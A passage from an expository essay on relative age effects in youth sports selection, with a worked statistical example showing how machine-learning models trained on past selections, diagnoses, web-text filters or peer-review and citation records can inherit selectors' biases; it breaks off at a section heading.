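The last row comes from a Tobit regression, which suits these data because it handles outcomes with many zeros, and about 45% of drafted players never appeared in the league. It estimates differences in an underlying productivity that can fall below zero, so the average difference in games played is smaller. Teams drafted Q3 and Q4 players more than 40 slots later than Q1 players who went on to play the same number of games. The error showed no sign of shrinking over the 27 years. It was about as large among the first 30 picks, though the smaller sample makes that estimate less certain. It did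 not appear among goalkeepers.

Fumarco, Gibbs and colleagues (2017), in *The relative age effect reversal among the National Hockey League elite*, found the widest gap among the best players. At the 90th percentile of scoring, players born in the last quarter of the year scored about 9 more points a season than those born in the first quarter, and at the 90th percentile of pay they earned 51% more. They also raised a serious alternative explanation, that the late-born players may simply benefit from being older again. A player must be 18 by 15 September to enter that year's draft, so those born from October to December wait another year and are older than the others when they start.

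The Q3 players are evidence against this idea. Those born between July and mid-September are the youngest in the draft, yet Deaner and colleagues found that they outperformed their draft slots by as much as the Q4 players did. *Age effects in NHL draftees* (Wang, Csiernik and colleagues, 2025) studied 10,485 players from the drafts of 1980 to 2024 and defined a lasting career as at least five seasons and 268 games. In the drafts since 2005, players born between 1 July and 14 September reached that standard at 1.61 times the rate of Q1 players (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 2.05). For those born later in the year, the ratio was only 1.24 (0.99 to 1.56).

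It is less clear whether this newer result holds for players drafted in the same slot. Wang and colleagues write that the advantage disappears when they account for draft position, but according to a note to their results, all the models already included it. The figures they offer as evidence have extremely narrow margins of error, so they probably describe how the effect of birth date changes from one draft pick to the next. The older study by Deaner and colleagues is better evidence on this point.

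Studies of academies have had mixed results. *A longitudinal investigation into the relative age effect* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) followed 364 boys who had passed through the academy of a fourth-tier English soccer club. Of these, 27 received a professional contract. The rate was 3.5% for boys from Q1 and 14.0% for those from Q4, an odds ratio of 4.72 in favour of Q4. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.50 to 14.85, because only five Q1 boys and eight Q4 boys received contracts. *Talent Identification and Relative Age Effects in English Male Rugby Union Pathways* reports that 20% of Q1 players and 50% of Q4 players at an English academy turned professional. Brustio and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 3,001 international soccer players and found that under-17 players from Q4 were about twice as likely as those from Q1 to reach the senior team. Among under-19 players,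 those from Q4 were about 1.5 times as likely.

The clearest contrary case is the Scottish academy that Craig and colleagues studied. Boys from Q4 made up 13% of its 512 players but received only 5% of its 100 professional contracts, while boys from Q1 made up 37% of the players and received half of the contracts. Craig and colleagues report that birth quarter had no significant effect on who got a contract, but their percentages imply that about 26% of Q1 boys and 7% of Q4 boys got one. A standard chi-squared test on those numbers finds a significant advantage for the older boys. The club seems to have repeated its original preference when it awarded contracts, which would also explain the difference from the NHL results. A contract at eighteen is another selector's decision, whereas 400 games in the NHL is closer to a measure of ability.

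Other results give the reversal weaker support. In *Selection of the Extremes*, Niklasson, Rietz and colleagues (2025) followed 2,363 players from Swedish ice hockey schools. Of the players born in Q1, 19.5% were selected for the national under-16 team and 5.1% reached the NHL, compared with 10.3% and 8.0% of those born in Q4. In a fuller model, relative age did not significantly predict reaching the NHL, although the estimate still favoured late-born players and only 121 players reached the league. Lemoyne and colleagues found that the best late-born NHL players of 2021–22 scored more points per hour of play than the best Q1 players, but the two groups did not differ significantly in games played, shot statistics or expected goals. *Relative age effect in elite soccer* reports that early-born players in European soccer are more numerous but no more valuable.

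### Explaining the reversal

Late-born players may have had to meet a higher standard to be selected. If coaches compare ten-year-olds directly, a boy born in December gets in only by matching boys who are almost a year older, so he should be more talented than the average January-born boy selected with him. Results from the German talent programme fit this well. Leyhr and colleagues found that across its four age groups, older boys were clearly faster and more skilful, with correlations of about 0.4 between age and test results. Within a single age group, the correlation with relative age was never above 0.06, which means the late-born boys were performing like team-mates several months older.

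But a late-born boy can also be selected because he reached puberty early, as many of the late-born players at the German handball camps seem to have done, and that won't help him at twenty-five. In the Swedish hockey data, late maturers were more likely to reach the NHL, whatever their relative age. The higher bar for late-born children therefore predicts that they will later do better than early-born players only where they get in through skill. It also doesn't fully explain the NHL draft, since scouts who recognised the extra talent would have drafted those players earlier. Deaner and colleagues suggest that first impressions from the early teens, and places on weaker junior teams, still affect scouts' judgement years later.

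If December-born academy players do better later because they had to meet a higher standard to get in, a model trained on academy players' careers will learn that a December birthday predicts success. That is correct for boys the academy has already selected. But if the academy applies the model to every nine-year-old at a trial, it will give the same bonus to December-born boys who haven't met that standard.

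Gibbs and colleagues proposed a more encouraging explanation, the *underdog hypothesis*, that years of competing against older and bigger opponents make late-born players more skilful or resilient. Morganti and colleagues cite a study of Belgian youth internationals in which those from Q4 tended to be more self-confident and were the most likely to turn professional. Hard competition could have helped them, but it could equally be that less confident late-born boys had already left. Deaner and colleagues found little direct evidence for the hypothesis, and Sweeney, Taylor and MacNamara (2023) point out in *Push and Pull Factors* that birth date alone is a poor guide to how much challenge a child faces. A better test would start with equally able children of different relative ages and see who improved more.

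Any such benefit is usually smaller than the disadvantage of being young for one's group, since late-born players remain scarce in most adult samples. The very top level may be an exception, as Deaner and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Q1 players made up less than a quarter of Canada's all-star and Olympic hockey players. *The relationships between relative age effect, personality constructs and achievement level* adds that late-born players can benefit only if an academy selects and keeps them.

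Under this explanation, a model would be right to treat a December birthday as a sign of future ability, because it marks someone as the youngest in the group, and being the youngest affects later ability. The birth month itself is not the cause, so if the academy changed its age groups, the old pattern would mislead the model until enough careers from the new groups had finished.

Survivor bias concerns the people missing from a study. A boy born in December who quits hockey at twelve never enters a draft, so he can't lower the average for late-born draftees. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own data. Deaner and colleagues avoid part of the problem by counting draftees who never played an NHL game, whereas Fumarco and colleagues studied only those who played in the league, but neither study includes boys who left hockey before the draft.

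In the rugby academy, 48% of the players came from Q1 and 8% from Q4. Q4 players were two and a half times as likely as Q1 players to turn professional, but the academy still produced more than twice as many professionals from Q1. Out of every 100 players, roughly ten from Q1 and four from Q4 turned professional. The NHL draft shows a milder form of the same pattern, with about 128 players from Q1 and 99 from Q4 reaching 400 games.

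The effect of birth date that a model learns therefore depends on whose careers are in its training data. A model trained on every child born in a given year would learn that an early birthday improves the chance of a professional career, but one trained only on players whom an academy or an NHL team had already chosen could learn the opposite.

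## A worked example of one biased selection

A model can learn either of these opposite lessons about birth dates from a made-up selection with only two groups of children. All the numbers in the example come from the normal distribution (the bell curve), not from a real academy.

### Two groups and one bar

Suppose 20,000 children apply to an academy, half of them older and half younger. Talent, T, has the same normal distribution in both groups, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The coach sees only a score. A younger child's score is T, and an older child's score is T + 0.5 because of the extra months of growth and practice. Everyone who scores above 1.5 gets in.

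An older child therefore needs T above 1.0, and a younger child needs T above 1.5. Let Φ(c) be the share of a standard normal population below a cut c, and φ(c) the height of the bell curve at c. The share above the cut is 1 − Φ(c), and the average talent of the people above it is φ(c) / (1 − Φ(c)). Putting in 1.0 and 1.5 gives:

| | Talent needed | Share selected | Number selected | Mean talent of those selected |
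| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older | 1.0 | 15.9% | 1,587 | 1.53 |
| Younger | 1.5 | 6.7% | 668 | 1.94 |
| Both | – | 11.3% | 2,255 | 1.65 |

About 70% of the selected children are older. The younger children selected are better on average than the older ones, like late-born players in the NHL draft, but in this example the only reason is that they had to meet a higher standard.

An advantage of 0.5 is realistic if the two groups stand for Q1 and Q4, whose birthdays are about nine months apart on average. Doyle, Bottomley and Angell (2017), in *Tails of the Travelling Gaussian model and the relative age effect*, built a model of the same form, with a bell curve that moves up as children get older. They estimated that a year of age was worth 0.69 standard deviations in the academies of English Premier League soccer clubs, which makes nine months worth 0.52. In teachers' ratings of pupils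 in England and Wales, a year was worth between 0.40 (physical education) and 0.77 (mathematics). Doyle and colleagues inferred the academy figure from the share of places that went to each third of the year, rather than measuring skill directly, and had to guess that 100,000 boys in each year group play soccer. Changing that guess has little effect on the estimate, since 50,000 boys would give 0.74 and 150,000 would give 0.66.

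In their model, a stricter bar also produces a larger skew even when the bias stays the same. In the example, older children would make up 62% of those selected with a bar of 0.5 and 79% with a bar of 2.5. A national squad can therefore have a much larger share of early birthdays than a village club, even if its coaches are no more biased.

### A large skew and a small loss

A fair rule would fill the same 2,255 places by talent alone. It would take everyone with T above about 1.21, which is 11.3% of each group. Their mean talent would be 1.70, compared with 1.65 for those the biased coach selected.

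The difference is so small because the mistakes happen close to the bar. About 460 older children with T between 1.0 and 1.21 take the places of 460 younger children with T between 1.21 and 1.5. These swaps affect a fifth of all places and exclude 41% of the younger children a fair rule would have taken. But the children wrongly admitted have a mean talent of 1.10, and those wrongly rejected have a mean of 1.35, so each swap lowers the talent of the child admitted by only a quarter of a standard deviation on average. An academy that checks the average talent of its intake would therefore hardly notice the bias.

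Doyle and colleagues make the loss sound much larger. They estimate that the relative age effect wastes 57% of the talent pool in Premier League academies, and their method would give 29% for this example. They count as waste every additional child who would get in if all children had the same chance as the oldest. Admitting them all would require the academy here to expand from 2,255 places to 3,173. Their figure fairly describes how many children lose an opportunity, but an academy with a fixed number of places would gain far less by correcting its bias.

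The loss can also be small when talent follows a power law, in which a few people are many times better than the rest, rather than a bell curve, which has few extreme talents. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, assume a power law and a committee that divides the disadvantaged group's true potential by a constant. (The example's additive bias also appears in the literature, for instance in *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations* (2025).) With two large, equal groups and enough bias to make the split 70 to 30 again, their assumptions imply a loss of roughly 1% to 2% of average potential. They study very short lists, such as two finalists for a job, where a single swap matters more. They prove that requiring at least one finalist from the disadvantaged group can raise the list's expected quality, depending on the strength of the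 bias, the relative size of the group, the spread of talent and the number of finalists.

### Four targets from the same academy

Now an analyst trains a model on the academy's data. In the table, b is the amount that the academy's training adds to the ability of each child it admitted.

| Training target | Children in the data | Features | Prediction for an older child | Prediction for a younger child |
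| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection record | Everyone | Age group | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| Talent | Those selected | Age group | 1.53 | 1.94 |
| Talent | Everyone | Score, age group | Score − 0.5 | Score |
| Ability after training | Everyone | Score, age group | Score − 0.5, plus b if the score is above 1.5 | Score, plus b if the score is above 1.5 |

A model trained on the selection record favours older children, as the coach did. Adding the score to its features wouldn't help, because the model would learn the rule "above 1.5" and reproduce every one of the coach's decisions.

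The model trained on the talent of the selected children predicts 0.41 more talent for younger children than for older ones. This is wrong for applicants, because younger and older applicants both have a mean talent of 0. The model makes this error because its inputs omit the score that the coach used. If the score were included, the model could learn from the selected children alone to subtract 0.5 from an older child's score. This correction is usually impossible with real archives because some of the necessary information was not recorded.

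Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove a general version of this contrast. Suppose managers held a group to a higher standard and used information that the data lack. The more biased the managers were, the more a model trained on the performance of the people they hired will favour that group, and the less a model trained on their hiring decisions will favour it. In the example, doubling the older children's advantage to 1.0 would lower the mean talent of the older children selected to 1.14 and increase the model's mistaken preference for younger children from 0.41 to 0.80. Rambachan and Roth also show that filling in the missing outcomes with zeros brings back the original bias. Here it would give the older group an average of 0.24 and the younger group 0.13.

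They checked these results on records of police searches in New York, where bias means searching Black pedestrians on weaker grounds. They hid the officers' stated reasons from the models and removed some searches from the data to create different levels of bias. As the bias increased, the model trained on what the searches had found put fewer Black pedestrians in the half it rated riskier. The models trained on the decision to search, or on search findings with zeros filled in for people who weren't searched, put more of them there. The data were real but the variation in bias was artificial, so the test confirms that the mathematics holds in messy data but doesn't measure how biased the police were.

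Either error can be the more harmful one. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares the two targets for a firm that inherits a prejudiced manager's hiring data. If the prejudice was mild, the firm does better training a model to predict the outcomes of the people hired. If it was severe, the firm does better training the model to predict the hiring decisions.

The third model in the table correctly subtracts 0.5 from an older child's score. It could learn this correction without data on the rejected children's talent, provided the same rule holds for lower scores, but it needs each child's age group as an input. Without that, it could only subtract the average advantage of children with the same score. At a score of 1.5, 65% of the children are older, so it would subtract 0.33 from all of them. These deductions are too small to change the order of the scores, so the same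 children would get in as before and the coach's bias would be completely preserved, even with perfect data on talent.

The fourth model's predictions are accurate but a bad guide to whom the academy should train. Suppose two children both have T = 1.2. The older one scored 1.7, got in and reached an ability of 1.2 + b, while the younger one scored 1.2, was rejected and stayed at 1.2. The model correctly predicts that the older child will be better by b, but the academy could have produced that gain by training either child.

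### The second selection

Some years later, the age advantage has gone. A professional team considers the academy's 2,255 players and again takes everyone who scores above 1.5. It scores them without bias, so each player's score is T + b. All the younger players pass because their talent was above 1.5 from the start. An older player passes if T is above 1.5 − b.

| Effect of training (b) | Older players who pass | Younger players who pass | Share who are older |
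| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 668 | 668 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 968 | 668 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 1,587 | 668 | 70% |

If training adds nothing, the bias disappears at the second selection. If it adds 0.5, the first result recurs exactly, and a larger b changes nothing more because everyone already passes. If b is below 0.5, the outcome is the same as if the team had selected from all the applicants with a bias of b towards older children. In this example, the skew is therefore fully entrenched if being selected adds at least as much to ability as the original age advantage added to the score, and partly entrenched if it adds less.

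The team has treated equally able players equally. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) discusses a distinction by Bohren, Hull and Imas that fits this case. Direct discrimination means treating people with the same record differently. Systemic discrimination can occur even when the selector is fair, because earlier decisions have distorted the records it uses. With b at 0.5, about 920 younger children would have been good enough for the team if the academy had taken them. An audit of the team's decisions would miss these children because they aren't among the team's candidates.

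Doyle and colleagues argue that something like this happens in soccer academies, where the mix of birthdays stays "frozen" as it was at first entry. They cite Belgian figures showing 2.9 Q1 players for each Q4 player in the under-10 and under-11 groups, and still 2.7 in the under-18s and under-19s. The example predicts this when b is 0.5 or more. But the mix would also stay the same if academies kept most of their players, however little those players learned.

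### Noise, places and latecomers

The even split at b = 0 depends on a fixed bar, which lets the team turn away older players who no longer reach it. If the team instead has 2,255 places to fill and considers only academy players, it must take them all, so the share of older players stays at 70% even if training is worthless.

Opening the second selection to everyone would remove the skew caused by excluding latecomers, but not the skew caused by years of unequal training. If training had no effect, the team would fill the same number of places with the most talented of the original 20,000 people, and half would come from each group. With b = 0.2, 58% of those chosen would be older, and with b = 0.5, the share would again be 70%.

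With a fixed bar of 1.5 and no error in the scores, latecomers make no difference, since everyone with enough talent is already in the academy. They matter if each score also contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the spread of talent. The academy then takes 24.0% of older and 14.4% of younger children, so 62% of its players are older. If training adds nothing and only academy players can try out for the team, about 59% of those who pass the second selection are older, because some younger children who would have passed never got to take the test. If everyone could take it, the split would be even.

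Noise also lowers the mean talent of the academy's intake, to 0.92 for older children and 1.11 for younger ones. More noise doesn't always lower mean talent, but Lu and Smits (2026) prove in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* that it can never raise it when the number of places is fixed. With a fixed bar, normally distributed talent and independent errors, more noise can raise mean talent only if more than about 80% of candidates would pass without noise, far more than in any academy.

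Unequal noise can look like bias. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) finds that selectors who favour neither group but judge one less precisely often take too many people from that group. If the example had no age advantage, and the same random error affected only one group's scores, 68% of those selected would come from the noisier group. The mean talent of those selected would be 1.11 in that group and 1.94 in the other. An analyst who saw only the academy's intake could easily mistake this for a bias of 0.5. For birth dates, bias is the better explanation because there is direct evidence of the age advantage, such as the sprint times of older Swedish children.

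Real academies are neither completely closed to later entrants nor completely open to them. Thieschäfer and colleagues point out that handball players whom selectors pass over get less support and weaker competition, which makes it harder to enter the system later. But many soccer players do join an academy after the age of twelve, and talent changes during childhood, whereas T is fixed here. Some children also quit the sport. *A behavioural dynamic model of the relative age effect* (2014) includes quitting in a fuller simulation of Canadian youth hockey, in which older children get more training and younger ones quit more often. Starting from the birth dates of Canadians in general, the simulation accounts for 87% of the variation in NHL players' birth months. The fit is good, but it can't establish how much of the pattern comes from training and how much from quitting, since both push the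 birth months in the same direction.

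## Models trained to predict past selections

The model trained on the selection record is the easiest of the four in the academy example to build, because every academy knows whom it selected. Researchers have built similar models for youth soccer, and AI developers have built them to choose web text and judge research papers. Their reported accuracy can be very high, but it measures how well they predict past selections rather than how well they find talent.

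### What the accuracy measures

A classifier fitted to the selection decision D estimates P(D = 1 | X), the probability that the selectors chose a case with features X. If the previous coaches chose 60% of the boys who were about 141 cm tall and ran the sprint in about 5.1 seconds, the model's output for the next such boy will be close to 0.6, regardless of how good those boys were as adults.

Researchers test the model by counting how often it agrees with the selectors on new cases. Suppose the academy tests two models on its 20,000 applicants. One matches the coach's decision every time and scores 100%. The other admits the same number of children on talent alone. It disagrees with the coach about roughly 920 children, so it scores only 95.4%, even though it selects better for talent.

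Many studies instead report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model scores a random selected child higher than a random rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model that copies the coach would again get a perfect score.

The probabilities are also easy to misread as chances of success. Bergkamp, Niessen and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Issues in Soccer Talent Identification Research*, warn against confusing the selection ratio, the share of candidates who are selected, with the base rate, the share who would succeed if there were no selection. In their illustration, a federation selects 5% of 100,000 under-12 players, but only 1% of the 100,000 have the ability to become excellent elite adults. If a model trained on those selections gives a boy a score of 0.9, the federation would very probably select him, but his chance of an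 elite career could still be small.

### Deleting the birth date

Leaving birth dates out of the data does not change the predictions of a model that has the score, because the coach in the example looked only at the score, which already favoured older children. In symbols, if the coach's decision D depends only on the score S, then P(D = 1 | S, A) = P(D = 1 | S), where A is relative age. About 70% of the children the model picks will therefore still be older. The same reasoning applies to a real trial to the extent that height, sprint time and jump capture what impressed the coach.

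Deleting birth dates helps more when a coach asks for each child's birthday and adds a bonus to the older children's marks. Isley and colleagues' result implies that a model trained on those marks without birth dates passes on the bonus only to the extent that the other features predict who is older. Suppose older children are half a standard deviation ahead on each of several traits, and the traits are otherwise unrelated. With one trait, the best guess at whether a child is older is right 60% of the time, and the model passes on about 6% of the bonus. With three traits, such as height, sprint and jump, the figures are 67% and 16%. With ten, they are 79% and 41%. Ten real measurements would reveal less about age, because real traits are correlated even among children of the same age. Tall children, for example, also tend to jump further.

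How much the features reveal about relative age also depends on who is in the data. Test results would reveal almost nothing about it among the boys already in Germany's talent programme, whom Leyhr and colleagues studied, but the same tests would reveal much more at an open trial.

### A soccer model from Yunnan

In October 2024, 398 children aged 7 to 12 took tests at an elite training camp in Yunnan province, in southwest China. Coaches from the provincial football association picked 142 of them as elite. *Explainable machine learning for age-specific talent identification in Chinese youth football* (Tong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict those picks. The features included height, weight, sprint, jump, dribbling, passing, a personality questionnaire and coaches' ratings of play in small-sided matches.

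| Age group | Children | Picked by coaches | Children in test set | Test AUC (95% confidence interval) | Most influential feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under-8 | 66 | 21 | 14 | 0.900 (0.644 to 1.000) | Dribbling speed |
| Under-10 | 85 | 33 | 17 | 0.957 (0.818 to 1.000) | Dribbling speed |
| Under-12 boys | 160 | 59 | 32 | 0.954 (0.875 to 1.000) | Left-foot shooting |
| Under-12 girls | 87 | 29 | 18 | 0.944 (0.740 to 1.000) | Coaches' rating of tactics |

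These high AUCs come from tiny test sets. The other published results for the under-8s imply a test set of four selected children and ten others. That makes 40 pairs, and an AUC of 0.900 means the model ranked 36 of them correctly. Tong and colleagues also tried three algorithms on each age group and reported the one with the highest AUC on the test set, which tends to inflate the result. For the under-10s, the AUC was only 0.804 in cross-validation, which holds out each part of the training data in turn for testing.

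Some of the agreement is also to be expected, because coaches' choices are easy to predict from coaches' ratings. The association's expert coaches rated the children's match play, and its selections rested on expert coaches' views of matches at the same camp. *The Role of Machine Learning in Talent Identification for Team Sports* (Tang, Wei and Tan, 2026) raises this concern about other studies, where such ratings could introduce bias into the features or overlap with the outcome.

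The age groups were two years wide. One child in the under-8 group could be just seven and another almost nine, a gap of more than a quarter of the younger child's life. The dataset had no exact birth dates, so it can't show how many of the selected children were relatively old for their group. Some differences between the selected children and the rest are what one would expect if many of them were. The selected under-12 boys were on average 5.7 cm taller than the others, jumped 21 cm further and were 0.32 seconds faster over 30 metres. The selected under-10s were also faster and jumped further, but they were hardly any taller than the rest (138.0 cm against 137.8 cm).

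Tong and colleagues acknowledge that relative age may have inflated the apparent importance of jumping, sprinting and dribbling, particularly in the two youngest groups. They also expect any model trained on past selections to reproduce the selectors' biases. If coaches undervalued mental toughness, for example, the model would learn to ignore it. Personality scores had little influence in their results, and one explanation they offer is that coaches at a short camp notice speed and skill more easily than character. They want coaches to use such models to support their own judgement, not replace it.

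For future studies, they recommend collecting birth dates and either adding birth quarter as a feature or analysing the quarters separately. A separate analysis could reveal a preference for older children. Neither adding birth quarter as a feature nor deleting it would remove that preference from a model trained on the coaches' picks.

### The check against national selection

A month after the tests, the Chinese Football Association chose 15 of the 160 under-12 boys for its national elite camp. Tong and colleagues compared their model's scores with these choices and called the comparison "a rigorous form of external validation". But 14 of the 15 boys had already been provincial picks, which the model had learned to predict, so any good imitation of the provincial list would have done well in the comparison.

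The provincial list did slightly better than the model trained to imitate it. The province picked 59 boys, including 14 of the 15 national choices. The model's published results imply that it flagged about 58 boys, including 13 of the 15. The 15 boys it scored highest included six national choices, or seven with a different algorithm. Fifteen names drawn at random from the provincial list would include three or four on average, so the model's ranking may add some information, but a difference of two or three boys could easily be luck. The model had also apparently been trained on the provincial decisions for about 128 of the 160 boys.

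Provincial and national selectors agreed almost as closely as the number of boys each chose allowed. Tong and colleagues conclude that the selectors differed substantially, because Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.269. But the province chose 59 boys and the national association 15, so kappa would have been only 0.30 even if all 15 had come from the provincial list.

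The model was also meant to find players whom the selectors had overlooked. It gave a score of at least 0.7 to 15 boys the national association had left out, and Tong and colleagues call these boys potentially underestimated. They describe the five with the highest scores, all of whom were provincial picks. A model trained on provincial picks should score such boys highly, so their high scores are weak evidence that the national selectors made a mistake.

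The national selectors were also judging the same boys at nearly the same age. If selectors at both levels prefer boys who mature early, their agreement only confirms that they share that preference. An independent check would use an outcome that selectors don't decide, such as measured performance in adulthood, and would include the boys the province rejected.

### How common this target is

The Yunnan study's problems are typical of the field. Tang and colleagues reviewed 27 studies that used machine learning to identify young talent in team sports, and judged 16 of them (59%) to be at high risk of bias. The most common faults were in the analysis, such as small samples and no external validation (testing on data from elsewhere). *Artificial intelligence in football talent identification* (Zhou, Arede and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 soccer studies, some of which Tang and colleagues also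 covered, and found that none reported external validation.

Tang and colleagues name eight of the 27 studies (30%) as mainly predicting selection. These include models of who gets into or stays in soccer academies, county cricket programmes, regional rugby teams and sports schools, and of who is drafted in Australian football. They conclude that most of the studies focused on predicting selection, which doesn't match this count. A broader definition raises the count slightly by including, for example, a study in which a model chose positions and line-ups for a youth soccer team and was judged by how closely its choices matched the coaches'.

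Better data tend to give less impressive results. The largest study listed in the review, with 13,876 athletes, had an AUC below 0.70 for predicting selection in a soccer academy. A smaller study reported accuracy above 97%, but its data were unbalanced and it had no external test. Craig and Swinton's study of an elite Scottish academy used standardised measurements and a clearly defined outcome, and found that body measurements and physical tests did not predict professional contracts.

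Larger samples and external tests would show whether a model can predict selection at another club, but not whether selection was a good target. Researchers in this field were already using selection as a target before they adopted machine learning. Bergkamp and colleagues list 40 studies of soccer talent published since 2000, and only seven measured individual performance, for example by ratings of play, goals and assists, or minutes on the pitch. The rest compared groups such as "elite" and "non-elite", which usually means comparing selected players with unselected ones.

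A practical reason to train models on past selections is that no single number measures how well someone plays soccer, as a time does for a swimmer. Coaches watch a player for months and consider many things at once, so their decision can serve as a rough summary. Bergkamp and colleagues accept that argument up to a point, but they object that nobody has properly established how valid the coaches' judgements are, while there is good evidence that coaches favour early-born and early-maturing players.

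### Diagnoses, web text and research papers

In medicine, a diagnosis can serve as the selection decision. In 2018 Layton and colleagues used American insurance records to compare children born in August and September, in states where a child must turn five by 1 September to start kindergarten. Of every 10,000 children born in August, who are the youngest in their class, 85 had a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), compared with 64 of every 10,000 born in September, who are the oldest. There was no clear difference in states without that cut-off. Teachers and doctors probably mistake some of the youngest children's immaturity for a disorder, although doctors may also miss some cases among the oldest.

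A model trained on these records would estimate the probability that a doctor diagnoses ADHD, which isn't quite the probability that the child has it. Deleting birth month would not solve the problem if the features include teachers' reports of inattention, because teachers compare the August child with classmates who are almost a year older.

Most text on the web is of little use for training language models, so developers have to select from it. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish curated text from unfiltered web pages, and favoured pages that resembled the curated text. The curated text included Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The classifier therefore learned what kind of writing people had previously chosen for these sources. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*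 (2022) and applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. The filter was given only the text, so these differences must have come from topic and style. Its scores also did not match other reasonable standards of quality, such as factual accuracy.

AI systems that carry out research need a way to tell promising ideas from poor ones, and some developers use peer review records for this. *AlphaResearch* (2025) describes a reward model (a model whose scores guide another system) trained on reviews from 2017 to 2024 for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The model classified ideas from the 2025 conference with 72% accuracy, outperforming human researchers.

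Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, trained models directly on the decision to accept or reject a paper. They first removed authors' names, affiliations and formatting that would reveal the decision. Their best model matched 68% of ICLR decisions on a test set split equally between accepted and rejected papers. For papers with middling reviews, it did little better than chance.

Selection decisions are partly random. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, about half of those accepted by one would have been rejected by the other. Konan and colleagues estimate that even a model that knew each paper's exact chance of acceptance would be right only about 80% of the time on a balanced test, though they treat this figure as a rough guide because it depends on that one experiment. Inconsistent selectors can therefore lower a model's measured accuracy at predicting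 past decisions, and sharing the selectors' bias can raise it.

The models also did better with images of the pages than with the text alone. Figures and layout may reflect careful research, but they may also reflect how much time and help the authors had. If committees respond to polish, removing the authors' names won't stop a model from favouring well-resourced groups.

Citations look more like an outcome, since they build up over years and come from many researchers. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model called Scientific Judge, which was trained on 720,341 pairs of papers to predict from titles and abstracts which paper in each pair had more citations. Training raised the accuracy of its 30-billion-parameter version from 69.7% to 82.7%. Scientific Judge then served as the reward model for a second model that proposes research ideas. The second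 model produces several ideas for each prompt, Scientific Judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The second model thus learns to propose ideas that resemble the papers other researchers have cited.

Each pair came from the same field and year, which corrects for relative age, since older papers have had longer to collect citations. If the papers were matched only by calendar year, a January paper still has a head start of up to eleven months on a December one. Matching by date also doesn't remove other advantages. A famous laboratory's paper may gain citations because more people notice it, and the topic and wording of an abstract can hint at where the paper came from even without the authors' names.

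*ReviewGuard* (2026) uses citations to steer a reviewing model away from the reviewers' consensus. The model gives a paper a rating r from 1 to 10. Its target ĉ is the paper's later citation count divided by five, up to a maximum of 10. The reward is

10 − 1.8 × |r − ĉ|,

plus 4 points if the paper gets more than 150 citations and the rating was high enough. A paper that reviewers disliked but other researchers later cited 50 times would therefore have a target of 10. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) also uses a reward model for citation impact, in this case to improve the generation of ideas.

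Training a model to predict citations instead of acceptance reduces the direct influence of reviewers but doesn't eliminate it. Acceptance at a major conference brings a paper more readers, and some of them will cite it. Its citation count then partly measures the effect of acceptance, just as a player's adult ability partly measures the effect of the academy's training.

### When past decisions are the better target

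Outcomes can be poor targets too, and experts' decisions sometimes reflect knowledge that recorded outcomes miss. The best evidence comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The county uses a model that predicts whether a child will be removed from home. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out that many children at risk are never removed, because their families get other help. They trained one model on removals and another on the staff's decisions, using 46,544 calls from before the county had a model.

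Among the cases that each model ranked highest, the model trained on staff decisions found substantially more in which investigators confirmed the allegations or offered the family services. It was much worse at predicting removals. The staff had evidently recognised kinds of risk that removals don't capture, and a model could learn some of this from their decisions.

De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore combined the two targets, using the experts' decision as the label where experts seem to agree consistently and the recorded outcome elsewhere. On the hotline data, the combined model found many more confirmed cases than the model trained on removals, and predicted removals about as well. In simulations of hospital triage where true need was known, the combined model had an AUC of about 0.86, compared with 0.80 for a model trained on the outcome alone.

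The method assumes that consistent experts are correct, which can't be confirmed from the records. When De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated experts who all rejected every woman, the combined model's AUC fell to 0.60. The model performed well under weaker biases, where women were more likely to be rejected but not almost certain to be. Relative age could still cause errors, even though selectors take some younger children, because the coach in the academy example applies his bar with perfect consistency and the method would treat his bias as expertise.

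Coaches seem to know things that physical tests miss. *Science or Coaches' Eye?* (Sieghartsleitner, Zuber and colleagues, 2019) followed 117 Swiss soccer players for five years from the under-14 level. By the end, 20 were playing in the top three leagues or had been called up to the national under-19 team. The coaches' early ratings predicted this with an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for tests of fitness and ball skills, although the difference was not statistically significant. Combining the ratings with a wider set of data, including psychology, family support and biological maturity, raised the AUC to 0.93. Other coaches strongly influenced who reached those teams, so the outcome may partly reflect preferences they share with the original raters.

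A model trained on coaches' decisions can learn only the part of their knowledge that its features reflect. If a coach picks a small boy because he reads the game well, but the data contain only height, sprint and jump, the features can't explain that decision. The coach's preference for tall, fast boys is much easier to learn from such data. The model can learn most of the bias towards older children while missing the knowledge that made the coach worth imitating.

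## Outcomes recorded only for those selected

A model trained on adult ability doesn't have to copy the coach's decisions, but it has to learn from selective labels. Banks and courts have the same problem. A bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it grants one, and a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Researchers have since proposed several remedies, but most depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm.

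### When the missing outcomes matter

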